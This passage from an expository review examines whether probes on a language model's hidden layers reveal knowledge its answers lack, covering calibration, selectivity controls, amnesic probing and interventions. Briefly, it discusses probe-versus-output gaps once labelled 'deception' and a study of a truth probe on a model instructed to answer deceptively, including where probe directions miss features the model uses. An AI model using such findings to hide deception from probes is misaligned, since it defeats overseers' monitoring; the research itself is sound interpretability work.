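On BoolQ and SciQ, the model was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Most disagreements occurred when at least one was unsure. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. Earlier work called such cases "deception", and Liu and colleagues keep the word in quotation marks because it implies an intention that they don't claim to have found. They attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration.

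The comparison also favours the probe because the probe is trained on thousands of labelled questions, while the model answers without any. When Liu and colleagues finetuned GPT2-XL on the same kind of data, its answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but lost by 1.7 on BoolQ.

### A threshold in the wrong place

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes a model whose middle layers carried information missing from its answers. The researchers asked Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, whether each of 1,200 logical conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the rest differed from a valid conclusion by a single change in meaning. The model answered "YES" every time, so it scored 50%. A linear probe on layer 18 was right 90% of the time on kinds of argument it had not been trained on.

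The output logits also contained this information. When the model has to choose between "YES" and "NO", it answers "YES" if the "YES" logit minus the "NO" logit is above zero. This margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, but it was above zero for all of them, by 4.6 standard deviations on average. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Adding four solved examples to the prompt had nearly the same effect, because it moved the average margin to almost exactly zero.

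| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model's written answers were worse than the 4B model's because 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither "YES" nor "NO". In both larger models, the probe separated valid from invalid conclusions only slightly better than the margin did.

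The 4B model got 82 of the 1,200 conclusions wrong, and the probe was right on 52 (63%) of these. The probe's overall accuracy was 95.0%, so it must have been wrong on about 30 conclusions that the model got right. The probe was therefore right on 52 of the roughly 82 conclusions where the two disagreed, which were 7% of the total. Always following the probe instead of the model's answer would raise accuracy by less than 2 points.

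A misplaced threshold could also explain part of the CREAK result, where GPT-J's answers were barely better than guessing, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this. It can't explain the decline in Halawi and colleagues' experiment, because their accuracy measure already corrects for it.

### Choosing among many answers

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. They used four models from the Mistral and Llama families and ten datasets. The probes worked best in the middle to later layers and at the words that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. On TriviaQA, a general knowledge dataset, the probe for Mistral-7B-Instruct had an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for a measure based on the output logits. The threshold for counting an answer as correct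 matters less if a probe is only used to pick the best of several answers to one question.

Orgad and colleagues then generated 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct on TriviaQA. The default answer is what the model produces by always taking the most probable next token.

| Questions | Default answer | Most frequent of the 30 | Probe's choice |
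| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 63 | 67 | 71 |
| Mostly answered correctly | 88 | 99 | 89 |
| Mostly the same wrong answer, but correct at least once | 11 | 0 | 53 |

For example, when asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, the model answered "Caerleon" 29 times and "Blaenavon" once. The probe chose Blaenavon, which is correct.

The last row makes the probe look better than it is. The most frequent answer scores 0 there by definition, so even a random choice would beat it. Where the model was mostly right, the probe rejected about a tenth of the correct majority answers. Over all questions, the probe was 4 points more accurate than the majority vote for Mistral-7B-Instruct, but 3 points less accurate for the version of Mistral-7B without instruction training. The gain for Mistral-7B-Instruct was larger on school mathematics problems, where the majority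 vote was 57% accurate and the probe 70%.

The probes also transferred poorly. A probe trained on one dataset often predicted errors on another better than chance, but rarely better than the output logits did. The main exceptions were pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as recalling facts. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of correctness and no general one.

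A signal that predicts errors need not contain the correct answer. For example, a model may represent how familiar a question is, and models answer familiar questions correctly more often. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) found that probes could predict success when the model had read the question but not yet begun to answer. The probe's score also correlated strongly with whether the model would respond "I don't know". Such a signal can indicate that "Caerleon" is doubtful without identifying "Blaenavon" as the right answer.

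In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) compared answers to the same question, so a classifier couldn't do well just by detecting whether the model was familiar with the question. They generated 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book or which company made a vehicle, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They then paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and measured how often the correct one scored higher. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its internal activations does better on this measure than any score based on its output probabilities.

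One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. There are two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Scoring each answer by the model's probability of generating it ranks 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer is true, and scoring it by the probability of "True", ranks 5 correctly. A linear probe ranks all 8 correctly.

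The probe's score was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output measure's, averaged over three models and four kinds of fact. The difference was 57% for Gemma-2-9B but 14% for Llama-3-8B. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Moving a threshold can't close this gap, because it leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The gap is the best evidence in these studies for information that the output doesn't express. However, the measure counts ties as failures, so some of the gap may come from scores too close to the maximum to separate. In the Volvo example, the model gave both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" a 0.980 probability of being true. The probe had also trained on other labelled questions, so it may have learned what correct answers to such questions usually look like.

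Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised average accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%, although those answers included a correct one for 44.3% of questions. Even when the researchers added the correct answer to every list, the probe ranked a correct answer first for only 32% of questions.

Researchers can also test for unexpressed information by changing the model's state. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trains one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model will choose. The paper reports that adjusting the state brings the two predictions closer together. However, the first probe learned from the correct answers, so the adjustment may add information that the model was not using or did not have.

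### Has the probe learned the task?

Arithmetic makes it easier to check whether the probe works out the answer itself. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave Gemma 2 2B sums of two three-digit numbers and trained probes to predict the first digit of the result. They chose 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong. In the deeper layers, probes predicted both the model's digit and the correct digit with more than 90% accuracy. A probe that predicts the correct digit this accurately must be right on at least 80% of the sums that the model gets wrong.

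A probe could find the correct sum by reading the two numbers from the representation and adding them itself. If so, it should predict the sum accurately at any layer where the numbers are readable. Sun and colleagues found that probes could read the individual digits at layer 5 with 88% to 100% accuracy, but could predict the sum accurately only at much later layers. They conclude that the later layers contain partial, noisy information about the correct result, which the probe refines.

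That seems right, though the test doesn't measure how much the probe contributes. Reading six digits separately is easier than learning to add them from about 560 training sums. A probe that fails at layer 5 might still complete the calculation itself at layer 20, after the model has done most of it.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports a similar result for counting letters in a word. Probes can read the correct count from the model's representations, but the later layers make the model less likely to output it. The feedforward part of the last layer alone removes about 7.5% of the correct answer's probability. This supports the idea that late layers can discard useful information, although the size of the effect varies greatly between examples.

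Probes may also rely on superficial cues. When Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on conclusions without their premises, it still had an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.96 with them. It could often recognise an invalid conclusion because the sentence was implausible. When the invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped, the probe needed the premises, and its AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.59 without them.

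The problem was worse when the models had to write the conclusions themselves. Ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted with an AUROC of 0.95 whether the 4B model's conclusion was correct, while a probe reached only 0.82. Many wrong answers were obvious fragments. But such cues don't explain every result. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), the words and lengths of TriviaQA questions and answers predicted with an AUROC of only 0.59 whether a model's second answer was correct.

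In another task, Villuri and colleagues removed all surface cues. Qwen3-0.6B had to check an ant's final position after a series of moves on a grid. Every wrong position was the correct one for some other path, so the position alone gave no clue to whether it was right. For paths of two or three moves, the probe had an AUROC of 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output margin. For paths of four to six moves, the figures were 0.58 and 0.54. The probe could help where the model had partly followed the path, but it couldn't make up for the model's failure on longer paths, even with 1,600 examples.

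## Does an intermediate classifier show what the network itself uses?

An intermediate classifier can use any pattern that helps it predict the class, including patterns that the later layers ignore. Suppose a classifier halfway through a network predicts "wolf" and the network outputs "husky". The later layers may have overridden an early "wolf" prediction, or the network may never have used the features that the classifier relied on. Even when both predict "husky", they may be using different features.

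### Networks that have learned nothing

Alain and Bengio fitted probes to a small convolutional network for MNIST digits before training it. The probes' error on test images fell from 8% to 2% with depth, although every weight in the network was still random. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU. Random weighted sums followed by a ReLU give a probe many new nonlinear features to combine, and some combinations separate the digits better than the pixels do.

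An untrained network with ten classes is right about 10% of the time. If a probe on one of its intermediate layers is right 98% of the time, then on at least about 88% of all images the probe is right and the output is wrong. Kaya and colleagues' definition counts all of these as destructive overthinking, even though the network never reached a correct answer and then lost it.

The problem also occurs with language, not just with an easy dataset like MNIST. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a simple probe on BERT with random weights could predict the sentiment of film reviews better than chance. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead salmon in which a careless analysis found responses to photographs of people. The paper recommends also running every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. It reports that this eliminates some false discoveries from probing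 and makes other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise a single block to see what it contributes.

If a probe also scores high on a copy of the network with random weights, its accuracy is poor evidence about what the trained network learned. The trained network may still use the feature, since Hermann and Lampinen found that networks often favour whichever feature was easiest to read before training.

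### Did the probe do the work?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as "singular noun". For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags don't depend on grammar, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

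| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe scores 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task but is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The linear probe also memorises a lot.

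Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity, a strong clue to the part of speech, is harder to read from the second layer, so probes there have to rely more on what ELMo has learned. Selectivity also shows an effect of training that accuracy barely shows. On a version with untrained layers, the probe was still right 96.3% of the time, but its selectivity was only 20.6.

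*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks don't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but gets only one random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.5% on random tags, only 19.8 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The results probably conflict because a representation can itself make words easy to identify, so success on the control task doesn't come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations, which penalises a probe for complexity as well as for errors.

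The method doesn't transfer directly to image classes. Words from the training set appear again in the test set, but images don't, so no probe can predict random labels for new images. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sees a similar difficulty with properties of whole sentences.

Researchers can design a control for a specific shortcut they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will help when patched into another run. Earlier states help more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. As a control, the paper shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

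The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to mean that the representation really encodes the property, but the network may still not use it. Belinkov describes an experiment with Abhilasha Ravichander and Eduard Hovy in which they trained models on data where some linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' representations.

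### Removing what the probe finds

Researchers can directly test whether a network uses a piece of information by removing it and seeing whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from BERT's last layer, then projected out the directions it relied on, so that the representation no longer varied along them. They repeated this with new classifiers until none did appreciably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the reduced representation to BERT's output layer and measured how often it predicted the right word.

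Any large deletion can reduce accuracy, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. Before removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
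| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Part of speech clearly matters to BERT's predictions. A classifier can easily read phrase boundaries from BERT's representation, but removing them doesn't harm the predictions. Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations as important, but the evidence is weak, because removing them meant removing 738 of the representation's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random dimensions did nearly as much damage.

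The phrase result is also limited because BERT could see the word it had to predict, so it hardly needed grammar. When the researchers hid the word, accuracy started at 57.7%. Removing information about phrase starts and ends lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with 0.3 and 0.4 for removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information also had a larger effect in the middle layers. BERT may use it there and no longer need it by the end.

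A property can be easiest to read at one layer, while removing it does the most harm at another. For words hidden from the network, probes read part of speech accurately only towards the last layers, but removing that information did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12.

Removal is also rarely complete, because the method deletes only what a linear classifier can find, and later layers can often rebuild the property from what remains. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured how completely such methods change the intended property in BERT and how well they preserve other properties. Every method showed a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable at every layer. Deleting a property was much less reliable than changing its value, for example from a singular subject to a plural one.

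Interventions can also support a probe's findings. Belinkov cites work by Mario Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for singular and plural to adjust a language model's states. The model then did better on sentences that test subject-verb agreement, so it could use at least some of the information the probe read.

### Readable in one place, used in another

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) ran probes and interventions on the same 12-layer vision transformer, which counts black shapes in images. Such a network keeps one list of numbers for each image patch and another for a "class token", from which the output layer computes the answer. By the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the class token with more than 90% accuracy.

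Huang and Chang then took an image with two shapes and a copy with one shape removed, and swapped the class token between the two runs. The swap had no effect on the answer in the middle layers and changed the count only in the final layers. A middle-layer probe that reads "two" from the class token is correct, but the output doesn't yet depend on that information. They suggest that later layers are still writing the count into the class token from the rest of the image.

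In the middle layers, probes were poor at predicting the count from patches containing shapes, but swapping one of these patches could change the network's answer. In the final layers, probes predicted the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping one had no effect on the answer. This pattern held in 20 pairs of very simple images.

Patching an entire layer would always change the answer, because the later layers have nothing else to compute from. Patching is therefore informative only when it replaces part of a layer. If the answer then stays the same, the other parts may contain the same information. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this redundancy as a basic problem for causal methods, because it can lead different experiments to support incompatible explanations.

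A probe that succeeds at every layer also doesn't help locate what the network uses. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe distinguished two tasks perfectly at all 32 layers of the model Chameleon-7B, but interventions had their largest effect at layer 5. The two tasks used different words, which was enough for a perfect score at every layer.

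### A probe can find the wrong direction

Even if a network uses a property, the probe may read it from a direction that the network doesn't use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how this happens in linear regression, where the probe predicts a number instead of a class. Take directions along which the features vary independently. The probe's weight on each one is

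w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Suppose direction A has variance 1 and covariance 0.5, while B has variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, A gets a weight of 0.5 and B a weight of 10, so the probe points almost entirely along a direction that barely varies. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

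Researchers tested this on Llama-2-7B with probes for people's birth years. For each pair of people, they replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with the other's, then checked whether the predicted decade of birth changed to match the other person's. The mean squared error was 13.7 both with no intervention and with the unpenalised probe, but fell to 7.1 with a suitable penalty. A direction trained specifically to change the output reached 6.4.

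The unpenalised probe also did badly on new people, so an ordinary test on new data would have revealed the problem. The problem would not have shown up in such a test on a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. In that model, the unpenalised probe's error on new data was about a tenth of the penalised probe's, yet moving the state along the unpenalised probe's direction had almost no effect on the output. Accuracy on new data therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe has found a direction the network uses. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of interventions. Their theory covers regression, and it isn't yet known whether it extends to ordinary classification probes.

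Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for true and false statements in *Decodability is Not Causality*, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ranked these features by how closely they aligned with the probe's direction and, separately, by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". The top 100 features in each ranking shared only 12, though chance would give fewer than one.

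Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random ones. Removing 54 shared features changed 27%. This comparison favors the shared features, because the researchers chose them partly for their effect on the output. When the researchers chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. So the probe's direction mixes features that strongly affect the model's output with others that affect it less, and the probe's weights alone don't show which are which.

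### Does the tuned lens rely on the same features as the model?

Training the tuned lens on the model's output doesn't guarantee that it relies on the same features as the model, so Belrose and colleagues tested whether the directions that matter to the lens also matter to the model. Their method, causal basis extraction, works as follows:

1. Choose a direction v in a layer's state and erase it by setting the state's value along v to its average over many texts.
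2. Measure how much this changes the lens's probabilities, using the average KL divergence between the probabilities before and after. This is v's influence on the lens.
3. Search for the direction with the greatest influence. Then search for the next most influential one at right angles to it, and continue in the same way.
4. Erase each direction from the model's own state, run the remaining layers and measure how much the final probabilities change.

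Step 1 uses the average instead of zero because later layers may rely on a value as a constant. If a value is always near 50, setting it to zero could disrupt those layers even if it carries no information about the text.

At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the rank correlation between a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model was 0.89. If the objection to probes applied to the lens, some directions would have a large effect on the lens and little effect on the model, but none did. This is strong evidence that the lens doesn't depend on information that the model ignores, at least at this layer. But layer 18 is three quarters of the way through the model, so little computation remains that could make the output differ from the lens.

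A direction can also affect both the lens and the model's output, but in different ways. Erasing it might make "dog" more likely in the lens and less likely in the output. Belrose and colleagues therefore ran a second test on Pythia 160M. They took the ten most influential directions at each layer and replaced the state's values along them with values from another text. They compared the resulting changes in the lens's and the model's probabilities, using a similarity measure that is 1 when both change in the same direction and 0 when the changes are unrelated.

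Changes in the lens's reading matched changes in the output better in later layers, and somewhat better for the tuned lens than for the logit lens at every layer. A change in the reading at an early layer is therefore a poor guide to how the output will change. This fits the finding that the tuned lens's reading depends little on the input in the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### When is a disagreement real?

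A probe and the output can disagree for reasons other than later layers changing an answer, and each of these reasons needs its own control.

A probe may disagree with the network's output because it had too little data or training. To check, we can train the same kind of probe to predict the network's output from the last representation before the output layer. The network computes its prediction from that representation with a linear layer, so a good linear probe should almost always match it. If the probe doesn't match, at least that much disagreement comes from the method.

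Alain and Bengio warn that a probe's measurements are meaningless if it merely memorises its training images. The remedy is to give the probe fewer features or penalise large weights, choosing the settings on one set of new images and measuring agreement on another. If the probe can also fit shuffled labels on its training images, its training accuracy should be ignored.

Average pooling discards positions that later layers can still use. Training a probe on the full grid, or on a coarser grid that keeps some positions, shows how much of the disagreement with the output comes from pooling. These probes are larger and overfit more easily, so every version needs the same checks on new images.

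A probe trained on true labels is trained to differ from the network's output wherever that output is wrong. Training a second probe on the network's own probabilities, using images the network was not trained on, removes this cause of disagreement. Refitting the last layer on true labels can also change predictions noticeably, even though the features stay the same.

Two classifiers trained on different samples of the same data will disagree on some images. To account for this, we can train perhaps ten probes on resampled data and keep only the images where nearly all of them agree on a class that differs from the network's output. Retraining the whole network several times shows whether its output on those images is stable. If the output varies from run to run, its disagreement with one probe is weak evidence of a difference between layers.

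Together, these controls make a reasonable test. The figures below are invented, for a probe on layer 8 of an image classifier.

| Comparison on new images | Disagreement |
| --- | --- |
| Layer 8 probe on averaged features, trained on true labels, against the output | 20% |
| The same, but on the full grid | 16% |
| The same, on the full grid and trained on the network's probabilities | 13% |
| Last-layer probe trained on the network's probabilities, against the output | 5% |
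| Two layer 8 probes trained on different samples, against each other | 6% |

Of the original 20 points of disagreement, pooling accounts for 4 and the training target for 3. About 5 more occur even at the last layer, which leaves roughly 8 that may reflect a real difference between layer 8 and the output. The subtraction is approximate because the causes can overlap on the same images. Retrained probes also vary enough that we should look only at images where they agree. An untrained copy of the network would show how accurate a layer 8 probe can be without any learning in the network.

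The last step is to intervene on the network's features for the remaining images. If the probe predicts "wolf" and the output is "husky", we can strengthen the features that favour "wolf" in the probe, keeping them within the range found in real images, and run the later layers. If the output moves towards "wolf", and moves much less after equally large changes in random directions, the later layers respond to the features the probe uses. In that case, the early evidence for "wolf" was probably available to the network but outweighed. If the output doesn't move, the network may still use the information, because the probe may have found the wrong direction or other features may compensate. But we then have no grounds for saying that the network first decided on "wolf" and later changed its answer.
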